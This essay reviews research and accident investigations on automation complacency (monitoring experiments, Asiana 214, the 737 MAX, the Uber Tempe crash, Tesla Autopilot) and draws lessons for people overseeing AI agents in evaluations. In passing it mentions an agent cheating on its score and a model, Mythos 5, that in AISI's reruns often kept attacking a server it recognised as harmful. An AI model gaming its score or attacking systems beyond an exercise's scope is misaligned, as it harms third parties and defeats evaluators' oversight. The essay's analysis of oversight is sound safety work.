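The test lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had received only a warning, 80% did not notice the tenth fault before the readings became extreme, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. A run of correct alarms followed by a missed fault resembles what safety teams worry about, and the warning did little to prepare the students for it.

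When the aid overlooked another fault soon afterwards, the difference disappeared: 22% of the warned group and 18% of the experienced group missed it. The warned group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. The groups were so small that one student's result would change these percentages by about ten points, but the warned group's drop from 80% to 22% is too large to be due to a single student.

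Students who had experienced silent failures learned to look up more readings when no alarm was sounding, about 19 a minute compared with 14, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly than the others did. The aid gave a false diagnosis for the last fault of the test, and 74% of participants carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory that found the reverse pattern. False diagnoses during training led students to check later diagnoses more carefully, but not to look at the system more often while the aid was silent. People seem to learn that a particular function is unreliable without becoming warier of the machine as a whole. Similarly, a team that has caught an agent cheating on its score might check scores closely but ignore the agent's network traffic.

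More checking would not have prevented every error. One in five of the students who carried out the wrong repair had first looked at every reading needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. They did not use this evidence, or perhaps did not understand it. Counting how often a reviewer opens a log would not reveal this kind of failure.

### Information that helps and information that reassures

Telling people more about a machine can have opposite effects. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants how the automation's reliability depended on context. Participants whose automation had constantly high reliability, the group that usually does worst, detected significantly more failures than people in earlier experiments who had no such information. They also seemed to divide their attention more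 efficiently. Other differences between the studies could have contributed to these results.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with advice from an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

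The difference probably lies in what people could do with the information. Someone who knows the conditions under which a machine tends to fail can watch it more closely under those conditions. An explanation of why it fails may instead make each error seem understandable, and so less of a reason to doubt the machine. This interpretation goes beyond the evidence, because the two experiments used different tasks and neither compared the two kinds of information directly. If it is right, a good explanation of an accident could leave people less careful than no explanation, unless it also tells them when to expect another accident.

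### Taking the task back

Another remedy is to make people do the automated job from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, again with a flight simulation that combined tracking, fuel management and automated engine monitoring. Participants completed three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard had to take over. A third group left the automation on throughout.

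Returning the task to people improved their monitoring, whether it was done on a fixed schedule or based on their performance. The performance-based version doesn't interrupt people who are already doing well, but it requires measuring how well they monitor. The experimenters could measure this because they knew when the automation had failed. A manager who doesn't know which failures the staff have missed would have to plant some or use the fixed schedule.

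The result fits the attentional explanation, since someone who takes over the gauges has to look at them and may keep up the habit for a while afterwards. Ten minutes of manual work is a small burden in a 90-minute experiment, but manual work would be a larger burden in a job where doing the task by hand takes days.

### From gauges to agents

The experiments show that when automation fails, people can miss problems they would have caught without it. They are less useful for estimating how often this happens outside the laboratory. Most participants were students, who risked no one's safety and usually received course credit or a small payment. The study of professional pilots shows that experts can make the same mistake, but a laboratory manager can't use it to predict the error rate of experienced staff with a stake in the result.

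The experiments were also too short to reproduce the gradual loss of a safeguard over months. Skitka's first experiment involved a little over an hour of flying, and the longest simulated flights in the others totaled about two hours. The experiments don't show how long the remedies last either. Bahner and colleagues trained and tested their students in the same four-hour session, so the students' memory of the training failures was fresh.

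Experimenters also need their machines to fail often. If an aid failed on one event in 1,000 and each participant saw 100 events, about nine in ten participants would never encounter a failure, and the experiment would produce almost no data on how people respond to one. Skitka's aid therefore failed 12 times in 100. In real monitoring, failures may be much rarer and people may not be told to expect them, and both differences would probably make people less attentive. The experiments do not measure how much less, so extending their error rates to an aid that fails once in 1,000 events would be guesswork.

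None of these participants supervised an AI agent. The student who could check a recommendation against the instruments before acting came closest, since a person might approve or reject an agent's next command in much the same way. The student's job was easier in one respect, because the instruments were always right and in plain view. Someone approving a command may have to work out who owns an address, or what a long script will do, without an instrument that gives the answer. An agent can also justify its request in fluent prose. The work of Dzindolet and colleagues suggests that a plausible explanation could increase reliance whether or not that reliance is deserved, but the experimenters supplied the aid's explanations, and people may be warier of an agent that argues for its own request.

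The participants also had no say in the design, so their errors can't show why an evaluator would leave out a rule or a barrier. A direct experiment would tell a randomly chosen half of a group of professional testers that an agent had undergone alignment training, then ask all of them to design a cyber exercise for it. The experimenters could count how many in each half closed the network, wrote a scope instruction or arranged live monitoring. They should also ask how likely the testers thought the agent was to misbehave, because Skitka's students relied heavily on a machine they thought was worse than it was.

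## Evidence from aviation accidents, surveys and safety assessments

Aviation provides evidence on how professionals monitor a machine when their own lives depend on it, and on what designers assume about its users. Crews have crashed sound aircraft because they thought the automation was handling a task. A safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction in a particular way. The 737 MAX case is closer to that of an evaluator who leaves out a safeguard, but the crews' accidents show what investigators need to call something overreliance.

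### Crews who thought the machine was in control

Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 is the classic example. On 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 was flying on autopilot near Miami while its crew tried to find out why a landing-gear light had not come on. Somebody apparently bumped a control column and disengaged the altitude hold. The aircraft descended so gently that nobody noticed, and the crew did not respond to a chime signalling that it had left the selected altitude. The crash in the Everglades killed 101 people. Without an autopilot, one of the pilots would have had to fly the aircraft instead of looking at the light.

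Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, in clear weather. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the sequence of events. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach. The captain at the controls, who was still training on the 777, chose an autopilot mode to bring it down faster, but he had set a target altitude above the aircraft, so the plane began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft became too slow and too low and hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

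Cox, who worked on the investigation, reports in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that all three pilots told investigators shortly after the accident that they had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and maintain the approach speed. The expectation was reasonable in most circumstances, because the 777 had a "wakeup" feature that restored power when the speed fell too low, but the feature did not work in HOLD mode. Simulator training demonstrated the feature but not this exception, and Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception. One instructor who had come across it taught it to his students, including this captain.

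Flight recorders can't measure reliance on automation, so investigators had to infer it from the pilots' accounts of what they expected and from recorded data on how long the speed had been low. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reports the reasoning of two of the investigators. The instructor pilot did not detect the low speed for about 17 seconds, and the captain did not detect it for at least 24. During that part of the approach, they also had to get a landing clearance, run a checklist and correct a steep descent. The investigators knew from laboratory research that people handling several tasks at once check automated functions less.

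Sumwalt, a former NTSB chairman writing for Informa Markets, quotes the NTSB's cautious conclusion that the poor monitoring "appears to fit this pattern involving automation reliance". The NTSB also blamed expectancy, workload and fatigue, and nobody can say how many of the 24 seconds each factor accounts for. Still, this is better evidence of overtrust than a missing safeguard alone, because the people involved had said what they expected the machine to do.

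Cox found that Asiana wanted its pilots to use as much automation as possible and that these pilots had followed the policy throughout their careers, so their reliance on it was not a personal failing. The NTSB recommended more manual flying. Sumwalt also wanted it to recommend that Boeing redesign the wakeup feature, but he lost the vote three to one. Boeing made the change anyway a few years later. The redesign was probably the more dependable remedy. Four years after the crash, Sumwalt asked the captain of a United Airlines 777 whether the autothrottle would wake up in HOLD, and the captain got it wrong.

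### How common is overreliance?

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) looks for patterns across 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 first-hand reports from pilots and air traffic staff. The working group, which included regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers, also used data from 9,155 ordinary flights with a trained observer in the cockpit and interviewed 11 operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. It produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations.

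The group found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. Pilots were overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter of the 26 accidents, and in more than half they were "out of the control loop", meaning unprepared to take over. The first figure represents only six or seven accidents, and the group had selected accidents that involved control of the flight path. Measuring how much overconfidence adds to the risk would also require knowing how many equally confident crews landed safely.

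Data from ordinary flights show how crews can come to ignore a rule. An approach is unstabilised if, for example, the aircraft is descending too fast at a set height, as Asiana 214 was at 500 feet. The crew should then break off the approach and go around. On the observed flights, 87% of unstabilised approaches ended in a landing within all limits and another 10% in a safe landing that exceeded one limit. Crews went around in only 3% of cases, and 98% of those go-arounds exceeded some limit. Ignoring the rule therefore nearly always ended in a safe landing and spared the crew an awkward manoeuvre. The group listed the apparent lack of consequences among the reasons pilots skip procedures.

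The group also suggested that overreliance arises because the systems are very reliable, some airlines discourage manual flying, and pilots who seldom fly by hand may lose confidence in their own skills. ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee, later drew on the group's work in *Recommendation 16-10* (2016), which concerns how airlines should manage the flight path.

### Which skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether pilots' worries about their skills were justified. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, although only two said they practised at least sometimes with all the aids switched off.

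The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the permitted minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The pilots found it easier to notice a problem than to work out what to do about it. When an altimeter started to lag, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not checked and seven of the 11 who had.

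Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This fits the idea that people keep a skill by following what the automation does, but it could also mean that less able pilots are more easily distracted. The study had no comparison group that had flown without automation, so the pilots' loss of skill is inferred from their earlier training and from older research. If the inference is right, security staff who leave most of the analysis to agents may still notice an odd log but lack the practice to explain it.

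### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS could act on a reading from just one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

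Before regulators approve an aircraft, its manufacturer has to rate the severity of each possible malfunction. The rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (ASR-19-01, 2019) examines the basis for that rating.

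Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem by seeing the trim wheel turn, feeling the control column get heavier or noticing the change in flight path. It assumed they would then immediately pull back on the column or adjust the trim, which would require no exceptional skill or strength. If the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow a procedure that included disconnecting the electric trim with two cutout switches. Boeing made the same assumptions when assessing flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with the regulations and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft.

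An assumption like this can hide most of a risk. Suppose that a sensor fault sets off the software once in 100,000 flights, and the engineers assume that pilots will always recover. They would then expect no crashes from the fault. If pilots actually fail to recover one time in ten, it causes one crash in a million flights, or about one every three years for a fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day. The engineers could miss this risk even if all their figures for the sensor and the software were right, because the error is in what they expect of the pilot.

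Boeing tested its assumptions in an engineering simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it and watching how pilots responded. It was interested in their response whatever the cause, so it did not simulate the faulty sensor. A faulty sensor would also have made the control column shake to signal a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The pilots in the simulator had none of these warnings. Boeing later decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds and had pilots evaluate the hazard again, but the rating did not change.

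Boeing also had a reason to doubt that pilots would respond immediately. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. One slow response doesn't establish a failure rate, but it was enough to justify testing more pilots under harder conditions.

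### What happened on three flights

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off in Indonesia with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's column shook for the entire flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After countering it several times, the crew realised that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned the system off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

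On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, another crew faced the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November, the FAA ordered an expanded version of the runaway stabiliser procedure, with a description of the effects of a faulty sensor and an instruction to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off with a faulty left sensor reading 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew discussed the switches, and the recorded data suggest they used them. But the nose was still heavy, and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the switches were apparently no longer in the cutout position. MCAS activated once more,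 and all 157 people on board died.

The pilots responded differently on the three flights, and the NTSB found that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. One Lion Air crew landed safely, so recovery was possible, but the rating depended on pilots recovering promptly whenever the fault occurred. The Ethiopian crew knew about the crucial switches and seem to have used them, so ignorance of the procedure can't fully explain the accident.

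The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and judged the assessment, not the crews. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, emphasised that the agency had not analysed what the accident pilots did.

### What the NTSB asked the FAA to change

In ASR-19-01, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The main one concerns 737 MAX assessments that assume pilots will respond to a malfunction immediately and correctly. For these, Boeing should consider every alert that could accompany the malfunction, then change the design, procedures or training where necessary to reduce the harm if pilots respond differently. The NTSB wanted the same for all other large passenger and cargo aircraft certified in the United States, and it asked the FAA to notify regulators abroad.

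It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to build those methods into its rules. A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors in operating a particular design. Its remaining recommendations were for cockpit systems that show pilots which of several simultaneous alerts to deal with first.

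Other inquiries found causes that better assumptions would not have removed. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports an international panel's conclusion that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked to assess Boeing's certification plans properly. The panel also cited "undue pressures" on Boeing staff who carried out certification work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers, and weak oversight. So even when an assumption is in writing, it is hard to separate what engineers believed from what was convenient for their employer. This is harder still when an AI evaluator leaves the assumption unstated, because there is much less evidence to examine.

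### From pilots to a model's values

An evaluator can make the same kind of mistake as Boeing. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction, and the resulting lower hazard rating meant less demanding requirements for everything else. It based this assumption on general guidance about trained pilots, much as AISI's explanation referred to models with alignment training in general. It also tested pilots under easier conditions than a real malfunction would create. An evaluator would repeat this testing error by asking a model whether it would attack a stranger's server and treating its refusal as evidence of what it will do after failing at an exercise for three hours.

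The parallel has an important limit. Boeing assumed that pilots would be the safeguard, while AI evaluators assume that the model's own values will be. The pilots were separate from the software they had to restrain, although one broken sensor could both trigger the software and confuse them. In an AI test, the model is both the source of the danger and the safeguard. If it wrongly concludes that a real server is part of the exercise, that mistake gives it a reason to attack the server and also removes its reason to stop.

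Pilots want to survive, so their failures come from things like confusion and overload, which clearer alerts and better training can reduce. Clearer information may not stop a model that already recognises an attack as harmful and continues anyway, as Mythos 5 often did in AISI's simulated reruns. But an evaluator can test a model far more thoroughly than Boeing could test pilots, by running the same model through the same malfunction a thousand times with every distraction included.

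### Reporting and investigation

Rare failures are hard to learn from because each organisation sees so few of them. If a malfunction occurs once in a million flights, an airline that makes 100,000 flights a year will see it about once a decade. A hundred such airlines that share their reports will together see about ten cases a year. The aviation industry shares this information through confidential reporting and independent investigation.

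In the United States, pilots and air traffic staff can report their own mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Many also report to their airlines, where a committee may interview them and plan a response. Such reports can reveal what people intended and why, which investigators often cannot reconstruct after a fatal crash. Researchers can also use them to study neglected problems, as *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* did when there was little research on how to improve crews' monitoring.

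The reports can't show how often something happens, because people choose whether to file them and write from memory. They are also weak evidence about complacency. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, quotes an analysis in which being unaware of the automation's mode was a factor in only 6% of reports. The analysis suggests this may be because people find it difficult to report what they were unaware of. The 2013 working group avoided part of this problem by adding data from observers, who can see when a pilot misses something.

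Independent investigators can question the rules as well as the people who followed them. The NTSB told the Senate that it is not a regulator, sets no operating standards and certifies nobody, so it was not defending its own decisions when it criticised the FAA's guidance on the 737 MAX. It published that criticism less than 11 months after the Lion Air crash, while the accident investigations were still under way. A letter from the NTSB (2014) to Asiana shows that it issued 27 recommendations after the Asiana 214 crash, only four of them to the airline. The FAA received 15. Few AI evaluators face comparable scrutiny from independent investigators, which is one reason people have called for similar investigations of AI incidents.

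The system can still fail to prevent an accident after someone has noticed the problem and told someone else, as happened at Lion Air and Asiana. The Lion Air captain who landed safely told an engineer about the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light, but the aircraft crashed on its next flight. Rosenkrans reports that, according to Cox's remarks at a meeting, the Asiana instructor who knew about the autothrottle's exception called it an anomaly, but the airline didn't change its manuals or ask Boeing about it.

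### Hindsight and the flights that ended well

It is easier to tell which instrument mattered after a crash than during the flight. Cox found it hard to understand why none of the Asiana pilots acted during the 28 seconds in which the aircraft was too slow, with the runway in full view and several instruments showing the problem. But the pilots had to notice that something was not happening. Dekker's human factors report on the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 near Amsterdam devotes a section to this difficulty and discusses thrust levers that failed to move when they should have. Similarly, a line missing from an AI tester's prompt is obvious once an agent has attacked someone, but before that it is one of countless things the prompt does not mention.

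Accident reports are also a selected sample. Boeing applied its assumptions about pilots to all its models, and most malfunctions on those aircraft did not end in a crash. Two crashes therefore can't show how often pilots fail to respond as expected. The malfunctions that didn't end in a crash don't vindicate the assumptions either, because many of them may have been easier to recognise. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group complained that very little safety data captures what pilots do right. Malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of the observed flights, and crews routinely dealt with them.

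Automation has made flying safer. The group called commercial aviation the safest transport system in the world, with the lowest accident rate in its history. It credited automated systems with a significant part of the improvement, alongside better training, procedures and data. Systems that warn of approaching terrain helped greatly reduce the risk of flying a working aircraft into the ground. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman at the time of the Asiana report, also told the board's public meeting that automation had made aviation safer, according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots.

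Even the Asiana crash is a poor argument for less automation. According to Sumwalt, the NTSB found that if the wakeup feature had been available on the final approach, it would probably have increased power about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident.

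## Evidence from driver assistance and automated-vehicle testing

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the accident from another industry that most closely resembles an AI evaluation going wrong. On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing an unfinished driving system on a public road, with some of the car's ordinary safety features switched off, when the car killed a woman who was not involved in the test.

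### The Tempe crash

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its own driving system in a Volvo XC90. The car was travelling at about 45 mph when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for jaywalkers, although its operators routinely encountered them.

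The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert during that second. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the crash within Uber's braking limits. Uber had designed it to slow the car gradually in that situation and sound an alert, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

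The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

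Uber had a real technical reason to switch these features off, but it had solved the problem by the time it resumed testing nine months later. It had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority, so Volvo's features could stay on. The NTSB criticized Uber for removing a layer of protection without replacing everything that layer did. The remaining protection was mainly the person in the driver's seat. Similarly, when an AI evaluator turns off a developer's filters, the risk depends on whatever protection remains.

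### What Uber expected of its operators

The operator had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to note unusual events on a tablet. Uber's three-week training course included exercises with motorised dummies that stepped out like jaywalkers, so the company had anticipated this hazard but left the operator, rather than the software, to handle it.

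The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. On the night of the crash, she was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the lap before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where it later happened. On the final lap, she looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

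Uber could have discovered this habit, because the camera recorded every trip. But supervisors seldom watched the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Uber made few checks, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Uber treated the violations as individual misconduct, although they were also evidence about how well its main safeguard worked. Because it checked only occasionally, there were probably other violations it missed.

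Until autumn 2017, each car had carried a second operator, who monitored the system on a laptop and took notes. Uber merged the two jobs after the tablet made note-taking simpler, which also allowed it to run more cars. Skitka's experiment with pairs of students gives some reason to doubt that a second person would have spotted the pedestrian in time. But a colleague in the next seat would have made it much harder for the operator to watch television for 39 minutes.

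### Who was complacent?

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber's test division had no formal safety plan and no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB included the pedestrian's impairment by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

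The board described the operator's long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is plausible, but hard to prove about one person. Her streaming account was active from 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she seems to have decided in advance that she could watch a programme, rather than gradually losing attention during an uneventful drive. Dozens of earlier trips may have persuaded her that this was safe, but boredom and the small chance of getting caught could have led to the same decision.

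The findings about Uber rest on firmer evidence, because investigators could examine the company's staffing decisions, software and records. They also fill a gap in the research on complacency, which mostly concerns operators. The people who designed the test relied on a safeguard they rarely checked, while removing others. The records can't show how much of this came from misplaced confidence rather than the wish to put more cars on the road.

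Arizona relied on the same safeguard. An order that its governor issued 17 days before the crash required developers to submit a statement to the state only if they tested cars with nobody inside. If someone was in the car, the state had no way of knowing whether that person was watching the road. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application from every developer, with a plan for managing inattentive operators. It also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to make developers submit safety assessments. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

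### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether making drivers look at the road would solve the problem, as it would if inattention were the only cause. The participants were 106 Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation. On a test track, each sat at the wheel of a car that steered itself and followed another car at about 70 km/h. After the participant's car had driven almost flawlessly for 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal either a stationary dummy car or a full garbage bag, about three seconds away.

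| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief instruction to supervise the car | None | Car braked by itself; one driver steered before it did |
| 16 | Two-page manual on the driver's responsibility | When eyes left the road too long | 5 crashed (31%) |
| 30 | Classroom training on the system's limits | When eyes left the road too long | 7 crashed (23%) |
| 30 | Classroom training on the system's limits | When eyes left the road or hands left the wheel too long | 9 crashed (30%) |

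In the first group, more than a third of drivers looked away or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the dummy car appeared. The reminders corrected much of this inattention. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers without them.

Yet 21 of the 76 drivers who had to avoid the obstacle themselves crashed (28%). The classroom training had explained that the car would not detect some objects in its lane. In the hands-on-wheel group, most of the drivers who crashed were holding the wheel. In interviews afterwards, many of those who had crashed told Victor and colleagues that they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on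 average, and the others at 3.8.

Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers who see a danger must also understand that they need to act. The pilots of Asiana Flight 214 mistakenly expected the autothrottle to restore their speed. Both cases suggest that someone monitoring an agent could read a suspicious command as it appears and do nothing, assuming that the agent will stop or that the command is part of the exercise.

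Inattention still played a part. In the five seconds before the obstacle, 38% of the drivers who crashed after classroom training looked away from the road, compared with 7% of those who avoided it. Drivers also rated their trust after the event, when they may have been looking for a way to explain what they had done.

People on a test track also have reasons not to react. A safety driver was on board, the dummy car was a balloon, and some participants thought that hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't be dangerous. The experiments also had no manual-driving group, so they don't show how many people would have crashed without automation. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared driving with and without automation and found that drivers began to brake or steer later with it.

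### A month with partial automation

Partial automation controls a car's speed and steering but requires the driver to supervise it. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with such a system, Pilot Assist, and filmed them for a month. The longer the drivers used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

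The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, corrected its announcement, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), after finding errors in how the video had been coded. The corrected version reports that drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

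*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed these ten drivers together with 19 others. The figure of 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks. The odds of driving hands-free with Pilot Assist rose almost tenfold from the first two weeks to the last two. Both ratios are based on very little driving. The original ten drivers used Pilot Assist on fast roads for only about an hour in the last two weeks, and had both hands off the wheel for 6% of that time, or roughly four minutes.

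Drivers in the second group almost never let go of the wheel, but the share of time they spent on distractions such as eating, grooming, and using a phone or the car's controls rose from 7% to 25% with Pilot Assist. Drivers in the third group were distracted for about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the beginning, compared with 15% to 19% when driving manually. The group used the system for 26 hours in all, far more than the other groups.

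Familiarity with the system therefore can't be the only explanation. In the journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that spending a lot of time on roads where the system performs well may lead people to relax sooner. The third group's introduction to the car had also emphasised the benefits of automation, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limitations. Either explanation is relevant to an evaluator whose staff use an agent every day and mostly hear about its strengths.

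### How owners see their cars

In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed about 200 regular users each of General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three groups reported being more likely to do other things, such as eating or texting, when the system was on. According to *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), where IIHS first published the results, 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

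None of these cars could drive itself without supervision, so this is fairly direct evidence of overtrust, more direct than a photograph of someone with a phone. But drivers can feel comfortable without looking away from the road. People who want a car that drives itself may also choose a Tesla or a Cadillac for that reason, so the differences between the brands could come from the buyers as much as from the cars.

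If the driver adjusts the steering, Super Cruise and Autopilot stop keeping the car in its lane, while ProPILOT Assist stays on, as IIHS explains in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. People who can steer without switching the system off may be more likely to see driving as a shared task. A requirement to keep hands on the wheel is a less convincing explanation for the survey results, because the versions of Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist in that comparison both had one.

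### Why some drivers stay alert

Fridman and colleagues (2019), in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They recorded Tesla owners in everyday driving and examined thousands of Autopilot disengagements. The owners used Autopilot for about a third of their miles but generally stayed alert enough to take over when a situation became difficult.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as vigilance. Reagan and colleagues recorded phone use and hands off the wheel, whereas Fridman and colleagues looked at whether drivers responded to trouble. A driver using a phone may still look up in time, so both studies could be right about the same driver.

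The owners also had more reason to be alert, because Autopilot at that time needed correcting fairly often, while Victor's participants had just had half an hour of almost perfect driving. In the 1993 laboratory experiment, people monitored automation better when its reliability varied. If reliability explains the difference, improvements to a system will make its supervisors less alert, and reassuring findings about an older version will not carry over to a newer one.

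Studying disengagements is also biased towards hazards that drivers noticed. If a driver misses a hazard and nothing happens, there may be no disengagement to examine. The owners also drove just over 100,000 miles with Autopilot on, while the US has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. Good behaviour over that distance is weak evidence about the rare lapses that kill people.

### The Autopilot recall

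NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it had hit stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to have played a role. The agency concluded that Tesla's methods of keeping people engaged were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. It described a gap between what drivers expected Autopilot to do and what it could do.

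In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, although it did not agree with the federal safety regulator's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering on roads it wasn't meant for, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

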